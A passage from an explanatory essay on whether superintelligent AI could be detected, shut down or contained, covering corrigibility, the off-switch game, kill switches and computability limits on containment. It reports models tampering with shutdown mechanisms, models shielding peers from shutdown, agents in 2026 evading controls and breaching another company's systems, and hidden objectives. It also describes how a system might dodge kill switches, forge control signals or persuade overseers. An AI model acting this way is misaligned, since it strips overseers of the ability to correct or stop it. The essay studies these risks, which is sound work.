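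This shows that a test result may exaggerate how well a model behaves elsewhere, but not that o3 had a secret long-term goal. Drivers slow down for speed cameras without having a hidden plan, and a model that calls an artificial situation artificial is only being accurate. The measured rate is likely to be too low, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

### Would there be any warning?

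Bostrom's story has people discovering their mistake only when it is too late. There are three main reasons to hope for an earlier warning.

Capability may grow gradually enough for people to notice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced its time horizon, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. A trend like this lets people see roughly what is coming and prepare for it. Individual abilities can still arrive suddenly. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Smooth progress can produce such a jump, just as a student who improves steadily may fail an exam and pass it easily a few months later. The evidence favours gradual growth up to the present, though METR's ceiling makes the most recent part of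 the trend the hardest to interpret. Gradual growth helps people recognise what a system can do, but not what it intends. In Bostrom's story, people trust the machines because they improve gradually.

Weaker systems may also deceive people badly and get caught. A child's first lies are usually easy to see through, and a system is very unlikely to go from never deceiving anyone to doing it perfectly. Researchers caught o3 acting covertly in 13 per cent of cases before its training, which supports this hope. If developers respond by training against the deception, they may remove it, or they may teach the system to deceive only when nobody is looking. Test results would improve either way. Developers may also ignore the warning. Lem's Golem XII refuses to work with a general after assessing his intelligence, then insults three members of a Senate commission. The Pentagon hushes the matter up,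 dismantles the machine and continues the series.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, may also let researchers read a system's intent directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability along with searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

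This is encouraging because it suggests that access to a system's internals and training data can reveal goals that conversation doesn't. But the teams knew they were looking for something, and the model was not a superintelligence trying to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a scenario in which an AI named Sable conceals its thinking from its developers. Outsiders may also be able to inspect less than developers can. ARC Prize, for example, could not see the reasoning that Astra carried from one step to the next in the harness that gave it its higher score.

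Interpretability would be least useful if the dangerous plan did not exist yet. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives good answers and earns money, because it has no other way to achieve this. Later it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more effective. Researchers who examined the system before then would find that its goal was to make its sponsor happy, which would probably reassure them.

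## Could a superintelligence be shut down?

If people found out that a superintelligence had the wrong goals, the obvious remedy would be to unplug it. Turing mentioned this in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He didn't discuss whether the method would work.

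Many people have assumed that a superintelligence could be shut down. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, in response to a scenario in which an AI wipes out humanity (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*). In 2026, President Trump said that we "always have something to stop them", which Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, takes as a hint at a kill switch.

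A superintelligence might be hard to shut down because it could stop people from cutting its power, it could have copies running elsewhere, and people's lives could depend on it.

### Stories in which the switch fails

In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine. Dwar Ev throws the switch, and his colleague Dwar Reyn asks the machine whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

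Brown doesn't explain how a computer can aim lightning, and the plot works only because the machine is all-powerful from the moment it starts. A real system could at first control only what its makers had connected to it. The story is more convincing about timing, because Dwar Ev could safely have left the machine off a minute earlier but had no reason to then.

The computer in Jones's *Colossus* doesn't need to stop people from switching it off, because a future North American government gives it irreversible control of the country's nuclear missiles, believing that a logical machine nobody can tamper with will make the world safer. Colossus soon makes contact with Guardian, its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the link between them, each computer launches a missile at the other's country and refuses to destroy it in flight until the link is restored. The leaders restore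 it, but thousands of people still die. Charles Forbin, who built Colossus, then tries to have the missiles secretly disabled during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, detonates one of the warheads in its silo and fires another missile at Los Angeles.

Colossus survives by making the consequences of every attempt to stop it worse than people are willing to accept. It doesn't have to be much cleverer than they are, because its owners have already given it the missiles. They also deliberately removed their own means of controlling it. A computer that officials could switch off would have been safer for everyone, but presumably a less reliable deterrent.

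In *Please Don't Let the AI Read This*, Safahi (2026) explains how he plotted a novel about whether and how a computer without hands could threaten humanity. His superintelligence, Hexelon, runs factories, power grids, water plants and hospitals better than people did. Nobody thinks of giving it this control as arming it. One man then finds the line of code that makes Hexelon wait for human approval and replaces it with an instruction to proceed.

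The survivors spend months preparing to cut the network everywhere at once. They manage it in about two minutes, but Hexelon expected the attack and has already stored its orders in thousands of separate machines, which carry them out without further contact. "You cannot unplug a plan that has already been handed out," Safahi writes. For this to work, Hexelon has to predict the month of the attack, which is hard to believe even of a superintelligence. Human dependence on Hexelon is much easier to believe, because people who get their water and hospital care through a machine would hesitate to switch it off even if it were no cleverer than they are.

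Some shutdowns in fiction succeed. Bowman disconnects HAL by hand, but HAL is a single computer on a single ship, and Bowman can reach its memory.

### Pulling the plug on a real system

Today's AI systems run on computers that somebody owns, and the owner can turn them off. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cut-off switch is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible, but that local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far, provided defenders know where a system is running.

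That condition fails if a system has spread. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, gives the example of someone using an AI to spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another. He says people would have to stop the copies on every device at the same time. If they missed one, it could presumably start spreading again.

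Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working if it didn't arrive. The authorities could then stop a rogue system without finding every copy, as long as all the copies ran on such chips. To keep running, the system would have to obtain the messages, whereas with an ordinary off switch it only has to keep people away from the switch. It might still forge the messages or persuade someone to send them.

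Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expects kill switches to fail in the long run. He told CNN that a superintelligence would be much better at persuasion than people are, so it could convince those in charge of the switch not to use it (quoted in Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI*). Requiring several people to agree before the switch can be overridden might help, but not much if the machine could persuade each of them.

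Dependence on AI already limits the usefulness of an off switch. Papernot points out that as businesses and public institutions automate more of their work, cutting off the computing power will also stop legitimate uses, at "enormous" cost. A hospital could manage for a week without AI that only drafted letters, but not without AI that had replaced its night staff.

A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would nevertheless require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, but it remains in committee. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a panel of experts to study kill switches, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports. He had vetoed a bill requiring them about two years earlier.

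### A machine that accepts correction

An off switch is much more useful if the machine doesn't resist being turned off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown. A corrigible machine may still have the wrong goals, but people can stop it and try again.

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the shutdown problem in 2015. They also wanted a corrigible agent not to deceive its operators and to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button with a loose wire. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires only that an agent shut down when someone presses the button, and that it neither prevent nor cause the button press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing it, because an agent may have a good reason to encourage its own shutdown. For example, if a program that controls a chemical plant predicts that its next step will cause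 an explosion, it ought to ask someone to shut it down.

Soares and colleagues tried to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button by adjusting its goal so that it values being switched off as much as carrying on. But an indifferent agent has no reason to preserve the button. If the button's wire were in its way, the agent might cut it rather than go around. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

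Thornley's own proposal is an agent that compares only futures of the same length. It would prefer a productive hour to a lazy one, but would have no preference between an hour and a day. It would therefore not give up anything to turn an hour into a day by blocking its shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can make the agent worse at its work. The method also treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain, so it doesn't fully guarantee corrigibility.

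### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the machine a positive reason to leave its switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

1. It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it.
2. It can announce the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead or switches it off.
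3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away old boxes from its owner's attic. It estimates an 80% chance that they contain rubbish, in which case throwing them away is worth +10 to her, and a 20% chance that they contain letters she treasures, in which case it is worth −20.

If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. If it waits, and the owner never makes a mistake, she approves the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Waiting is worth 4 more because the owner prevents a loss of 20 that has a one-in-five chance of happening.

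The robot's goal is to do what its owner wants, and her decision whether to switch it off is evidence of what that is. The robot therefore doesn't need to value the switch for its own sake or be afraid of doing wrong. But if a storm might cut the power at random, the robot would have a reason to protect itself, because a random power cut isn't evidence of what the owner wants.

Real owners make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the owner chooses wrongly, whether the boxes contain rubbish or letters. She then approves the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

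0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the owner errs more often than that, a robot that cares only about her interests should ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

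The robot's confidence matters too. If it were completely certain that the boxes contained rubbish, acting would be worth 10, and waiting for a faultless owner would also be worth 10. It would gain nothing by deferring, and would lose if there were any chance of her stopping it by mistake. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, its tolerance for human error shrinks as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Error rate below which deferring is better |
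|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | none |

This is especially a problem for superintelligence. A machine that understood the world far better than its owner would often be confident, and she would make many mistakes by comparison, like the toddler in the car. If the machine's confidence were always justified, ignoring her would do little harm. But a machine that was certain and wrong would also ignore her, and that is when people most need the switch.

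Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what its owner wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. For example, a robot clearing an attic would readily defer to its owner but move few boxes if it doubted that she wanted any of them moved.

Their model also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn what its owner wants only from her response. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, read her diary to find out whether she cares about the letters, and then decide for itself.

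The most serious objection is that the robot already wants to serve the owner and is unsure only about the details. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that giving an AI this goal is a difficult open problem. A paperclip maximiser could be very uncertain about human wishes and still have no reason to defer, because it isn't trying to fulfil them. The game therefore shows how a machine with a good but incomplete understanding of people could accept correction, but not how to correct one that doesn't care about them.

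### Could a superintelligence be corrigible at all?

A corrigible superintelligence would accept limits it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds this paradoxical. If the machine accepts the limits because it values them, its makers must already have given it the right values. If it is built so that it can't get round the limits, someone must have found a barrier that works against any intelligence, and nobody has demonstrated one. If it stays within the limits only because it isn't intelligent enough to escape, it isn't the kind of machine people were worried about.

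A capable machine might also accept correction because it reasons that it will achieve more if people trust it. But this reason, like its reason to trade with people, would last only while the machine needed them.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful about training. According to *The Veto Variable*, he thinks training that rewards deference and penalises attempts to avoid shutdown may well produce a system that stays corrigible. If a trained system reliably defers, people don't have to solve the problem mathematically. But a system that always defers would earn the same rewards in training as one that defers only while people can punish it, which is the same difficulty that the coin experiment revealed.

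### Models that interfered with a shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether existing models would let someone turn them off. The models worked through simple maths problems on a computer and received a warning that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some tampered with the shutdown mechanism so they could continue.

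These models seemed to behave like Omohundro's chess-playing robot. But their instructions were both to complete a task and to let the shutdown happen, so it may have been unclear to them which mattered more.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined this explanation in the same test environment, using the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that the model's written reasoning showed a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team told the model explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting.

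This is good evidence that Gemini wasn't trying to survive at any cost, because a system with that goal would not give it up after one clearer sentence. It could pretend to, but nothing in the findings suggests it did. A member of the Palisade team agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to finish tasks, and denied having claimed otherwise.

Even if ambiguity explains the behaviour, that is less reassuring about instructions in general, because instructions that seem clear to their writer may still leave a model with a reason to resist, and people can't anticipate every conflict between a task and a shutdown. One critic of the ambiguity account compared the models to someone taking a maths quiz who has been told to give up the pen if anyone tries to take it. Most people would not respond by hiding the pen. The behaviour also still fits instrumental convergence,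 since shutdown would interrupt the model's goal of completing the maths task.

Researchers at the University of California later reported that models sometimes acted to keep other models from being shut down, which they called peer preservation. This behaviour is harder to explain by an unfinished task. In Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be copying human concern for others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Both explanations are speculative, but if either is right, a machine might object to another machine's shutdown even when its own work could continue, and a plan to use one AI system to switch off another could fail.

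All of these tests put models in situations that researchers had invented, and fixed scenarios can end up in the data used to train later models. A model might then do well because it had seen the test before. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes inserting shutdown requests at different points in records of AI systems doing ordinary tasks, so that researchers can keep making new tests from fresh material. Varying the timing would also help to show whether a system stops as readily near the end of a task as at the beginning.

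### The incidents of 2026

More evidence came from outside such experiments in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents evaded the controls on a security test and broke into another company's systems. In a statement quoted by the Free Press Journal, OpenAI called this "a ‘warning shot’ for us and for the world". It said that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents could now get round technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels, and take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

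OpenAI realised about a week after the attack that its own agents were probably responsible. It moved to contain them, and later paused some of its training for two weeks. It paused further work in September after more agents exceeded their authorised limits.

The developer could still stop its systems, so the incidents don't support the claim that present AI is already beyond control. They do show that an off switch is not enough, because for about a week OpenAI could have turned off the agents but did not know it had a reason to. Wiener worried about this kind of delay, and a week is a long time for agents that work much faster than people do.

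The incidents' implications for a superintelligence are less clear. They make it less plausible that AI systems will stay within their limits just because their makers intend them to. Investigators could work out afterwards what these agents had done, but a much more capable system might leave fewer traces or take precautions against being stopped. However, developers who have been through such an incident can improve their monitoring before they build anything stronger.

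### Will there be later chances to intervene?

Some critics of the fear of superintelligence argue that people will have many opportunities to prevent a disaster. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The critics say humanity can decide not to build a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer, for example, is "don't build one." If someone builds a dangerous system anyway, the critics say, people can refuse to connect it to weapons, keep control of the resources it needs, and switch it off if it becomes threatening.

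Blake Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity, make its chips and build its data centres. It would therefore want to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only if the economy were fully automated, and people could reconsider at each of the many steps towards full automation.

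In 1863, Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for much the same reason. Machines' dependence on people would give people some protection from extinction while it lasted, but not necessarily control, just as farmers depend on their cows without being controlled by them. People might also end that dependence without ever deciding to, by continuing to automate because each step saved money.

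Swoboda and colleagues think the opportunities to shut down a superintelligence once it exists are unpromising. It could make money on financial markets, break into military networks through unknown security flaws, and copy itself to many locations. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. This is a strong reply to Schmidt, who imagined people noticing the threat and the machine waiting for them to act. But a machine that hacks better than any human still might not be able to break into everything immediately, and just after training it may still depend on a single company's servers.

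In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether better security would have saved the world from Sable, the AI in their scenario. Governments could require laboratories to check orders for dangerous DNA, for example, or make a huge effort to secure the internet. They think this probably wouldn't help much, because a superintelligence that found one route closed would use another, perhaps buying robots or founding a religion. They conclude that the only realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

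Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that any channel through which a machine can do good is also one through which it can do harm. A doctor, for example, could use a prescription pad to poison a patient. But pharmacists check prescriptions, and a doctor who can harm one patient can't necessarily take over the country. Whether a narrow channel would be enough for a superintelligence depends on how much it could achieve through that channel before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect it to find routes that nobody can foresee. They may well be right, but this is difficult to test, because closing the routes we know about would not be evidence against it.

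The two sides disagree less about the period before a superintelligence exists. Pinker's advice is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, and Swoboda and colleagues also consider this the more promising time to act. If capability grows gradually, developers will build many systems that are strong enough to cause alarm but weak enough to stop, as they did in 2026. Each would give people a chance to change course, but they would have to recognise that the next system might be too strong to stop, which would be hard if nobody knew when that point would come.

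Developers would also have to agree to stop. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading laboratory took part. Swoboda and colleagues infer that developers are unlikely to act responsibly when the stakes are highest. OpenAI's pause of some of its work in 2026 weakens that inference a little. In September, the heads of several leading AI companies supported a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down, though others, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, opposed it. But a short pause after an accident is easier than an indefinite one before anything has gone wrong, especially when competitors may carry on. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch would be trivial to build, the incentives are "just not aligned" to use it.

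## What computability theory proves about recognition and containment

People would have less need of an off switch if a program could read the code of any AI system and report whether running it would hurt anyone. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021; preprint 2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that nobody can write such a program, however good computers become. They also argue that no program can reliably recognise a superintelligence. The proof is short and correct, but it implies much less about real machines than the title suggests.

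### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten stops at zero, while one that counts upwards from ten never stops on its own. The halting problem is to find a procedure that, given any program and any input, correctly determines in a finite time whether the program would eventually stop.

Running the program and watching it is not enough. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares this to waiting for a kettle to boil. If it boils, you have your answer, but until then you can't tell whether it ever will.

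Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that always gives the right answer.
2. Use it to write a second program, which I'll call Contrary. Contrary takes the code of any program and asks the checker whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input.
3. Contrary then does the opposite. If the checker answers "it stops", Contrary runs forever. If the checker answers "it runs forever", Contrary stops.
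4. Now give Contrary its own code. If the checker predicts that Contrary will stop, it runs forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops.
5. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single procedure answers every case correctly. Some cases may still be easy, such as the countdown from ten.

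### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues divide containment into two tasks. The first is to decide whether a program would harm people, and the second is to let it run if and only if it wouldn't. They show that the first task is undecidable:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could decide, for every program and input, whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world. If T ever finishes, HaltHarm does something that harms people.
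3. T can't hurt anyone while it is sealed off, so HaltHarm harms people if T stops and is harmless if T runs forever.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Nothing can do that, so Harm can't exist.

Even a very short program can be hard to check. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Pérez-Acle describes a program that must never open a safe, but that tests the even numbers in turn and opens the safe if it finds an exception to the conjecture. In tests of up to a million steps, it doesn't open the safe. But to certify that it never will, a checker would have to prove the conjecture.

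The theorem concerns programs in general. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program a computer can run, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any of those programs. They conclude that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence in every case.

### Rice's theorem and recognition

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program does with each input, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can tell for every login program whether it accepts exactly one password. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*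 that the theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's description, such as its size, which a checker can measure.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to superintelligence. As with HaltHarm, one can build a program that runs an arbitrary computation first and then a superintelligent program. The combined program behaves like a superintelligence if the computation stops, and never answers anything if it doesn't. A perfect recogniser of superintelligence would therefore solve the halting problem.

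This assumes that a superintelligent program is possible. If it isn't, a recogniser that always answers "no" is always right. Rice's theorem also concerns only what a program computes, not how fast, so a program that gives a diagnosis in a second counts the same as one that takes a million years to give the same diagnosis.

Rice's theorem doesn't imply that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", although Alfonseca and colleagues infer this. The claim may be true for other reasons, such as the limits of present tests. The theorem also implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it plays good chess, but people know that the best chess programs beat every human player because they have watched the programs win.

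### What the press reported

The journal version attracted wide coverage in January 2021. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, matches the theorem where it states that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would produce harm. Its earlier statement that it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI does not match the theorem.

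Most reports followed the first. The headline of Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) includes the answer "No". According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That's the Good News* (2021), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, the research "quashes any hope for detecting" such a machine when it is about to come into existence. The paper's wording probably encouraged this. The abstract of the 2016 preprint describes containment as impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract uses the phrase "total containment", but the word "total" is not in the title.

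The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published a correction, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone who can read the code can predict exactly what it will do, so the theorem cannot mean that no program can ever be shown to be safe.

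The theorem shows that no single procedure works for all programs, but engineers want to know about a particular program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Researchers in formal verification prove mathematically that software meets its specification, and have done so for an operating system.

Alfonseca and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. They do concede part of the point in their paper, noting that some programs are predictable and that researchers make progress on undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions. Pearson (2016), reporting on the preprint for Motherboard, had similarly suggested that people might still be able to make an algorithm behave properly even if no other algorithm could predict it. Alfonseca replied that he didn't think anyone could guarantee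 that a superintelligent AI, if one were possible, would never hurt people. He may be right, but that claim is stronger than the one he and his colleagues proved.

### Would a superintelligence be one of the hard cases?

The limit on deciding harm for all programs can also apply to one particular program when its input varies. HaltHarm is a single program that runs different computations people give it. A developer could understand every line of it and still have no general way to tell which inputs make it dangerous. The same is true of any system that runs whatever code it receives and can do harm afterwards.

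Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence would be in this position because it could run any program. CSER replies that its makers could design it not to run arbitrary programs, and that a clever machine would have little reason to run them anyway. People can also carry out any program by hand, given enough paper, but they don't work through random ones to decide what to do next. The reply seems right to me as a point about logic, but it is less reassuring about current practice, because developers already let AI agents write and run their own code.

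CSER also observes that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. In support of this, Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, along with some designed to defeat a checker, and found that the obstacle was "adversarial rather than typical". An ordinary programmer will hardly ever meet it by accident, but a superintelligence with hostile goals might write such a program deliberately. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe how the program could contain a copy of the checker, run it on its own code, and misbehave if the verdict is "aligned".

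### Refusing to run what nobody can verify

A gatekeeper can defeat that adversary by refusing to run it. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy stops it when it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. A strategy that blocks every program prevents all the harm programs could do, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless ones. The theorem shows that no gatekeeper can always avoid both running harmful programs and blocking harmless ones. It does not rule out a gatekeeper that makes only the second mistake.

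Suppose that 900 of 1,000 programs are harmless, and a gatekeeper can prove this for 600 of them. If it runs only those 600, it turns away 300 harmless programs and lets no harmful ones through. Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, warned in the press release that a containment algorithm might accidentally halt itself, so people couldn't tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. To deal with this, people could set a time limit and refuse any program that hadn't been proved harmless by then.

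Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate in judging whether a machine is harmful. If every error is the refusal of a safe machine, nobody gets hurt, but people may lose something useful. Pérez-Acle proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because any finite set of checkable rules that never admits an unsafe program also excludes some safe ones. Longer rules can admit more safe programs, but never all of them.

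Developers can reduce the loss by designing software that is easy to verify. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts that already have proofs. They also describe a filter that checks each answer before it leaves the system and replaces any bad one with a harmless stock reply. The filter works for any system that always finishes its calculation, however strange its internal workings, as long as the filter can recognise a bad answer.

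Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that anything as capable as a superintelligence could pass a strict gatekeeper. They point out that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and argue that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. This is a claim about the current state of engineering, and the theorem doesn't establish it. If it is correct, a rule against running unverified systems would in effect forbid running a superintelligence, and its developers might not accept that.

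### Finite machines

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory and time, which no physical computer has. A physical computer's memory can be in only a finite number of states. If the computer receives no outside input and returns to exactly the same state, it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker could therefore run it until it either stopped or repeated a state, and would always get an answer eventually.

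"Eventually" may be a very long time. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, has roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks. A standard network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each answer, so it always stops, and a checker could test it on every possible input, but each extra bit of input doubles the number of tests.

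A time limit also makes every program checkable, since the checker only has to consider what happens before the limit. Pérez-Acle shows that for some programs, any checker that is always right must take about as long as the limit. To be sure that a system would behave for a year, a developer might have to simulate almost a year of its operation, presumably along with the world it acts on. Checking real machines is therefore possible in principle because they are finite, but that does not make it practical.

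Gumbau Mezquita argues that if an AI rewrites its own code, a safety certificate for one version may not apply to the next. He proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next change, and concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This conclusion goes too far, for the same reason the newspaper headlines do. A program might rewrite itself every night to print the next day's date. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but it would clearly stay harmless. For a system that changes less predictably, developers would need to verify each new version before it runs.

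### Defining harm

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined harm precisely enough for a computer to use. This makes their theorem stronger, because it holds even if people solve that problem. Without a definition, checking for harm would be even harder.

The same assumption is a weakness in proposals to build verified systems. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining which answers are acceptable. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it would not have helped the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, whose machinery did exactly what the program specified. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never open a network connection or delete a file. Specifying that an email must not hurt anyone is much harder, because that depends on who reads it and what they do next.

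## Stories that researchers write as arguments

Some researchers have written scenarios about whether a real superintelligence would escape human control, because no theorem settles the question and nobody can safely test it by experiment. To write them, they have to work out what a machine far cleverer than any author would do.

### A character cleverer than its author

Vinge ran into this difficulty at school. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls planning a story in 1962 about the first man to connect his mind directly to a computer. The plot included earlier tests on a chimpanzee, and his younger sister told him that everything except the chimpanzee sounded dull. So he decided to write the chimpanzee's story first and leave the man's for later. John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution" and now edited the magazine *Analog*, bought "Bookworm, Run!" and published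 it in 1966.

By Vinge's own account, which *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, he never wrote the sequel that Campbell is sometimes said to have rejected because nobody could write it. He once "tried something similar", and Campbell's letter of rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge quotes only the opening of the letter, so Campbell may have gone on to criticise that particular story. Vinge himself drew the general lesson that writers face this problem whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

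Vernor Vinge could write about the chimpanzee Norman because Norman is only about as clever as a person. Norman has a vast government database in his head, but he runs away much as a bright child might, taking his favourite books and a spare pair of Bermuda shorts. Authors have no similar model for a mind cleverer than a person's. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said that Mark Twain would understand the twenty-first century within a day or two of arriving by time machine, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

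Novelists can avoid the problem, and Vinge describes some of their methods in another interview, Blaschke's *Vernor Vinge*. A disaster can set technology back to a level that readers understand, or the plot can keep the superhuman minds out of view. In his own *A Fire Upon the Deep*, superhuman intelligence is impossible in some parts of the galaxy. But a researcher who wants to show what a superintelligence might do on Earth has to depict it directly.

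### Predicting the win without the moves

The usual reply comes from chess. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could have played as well as it did, so its programmers must have given up the ability to predict them, but they still knew that it would try to win.

*Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that you can be confident about how a game will end without being able to predict the moves. At every turn, you estimate how likely the chess computer Deep Blue would be to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a bizarre move, it is probably a good one for reasons you missed,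 whereas a bizarre move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about human players in *Belief in Intelligence*. He plays chess too poorly to tell Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster, and would guess the same move for both, but he would still bet on Kasparov to win.

If a superintelligence is like Deep Blue, a scenario's author could be right about the ending and wrong about everything before it. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, they guess that a superintelligence would attack with technology people had not thought possible, and compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of showing someone from the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it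 as a good way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

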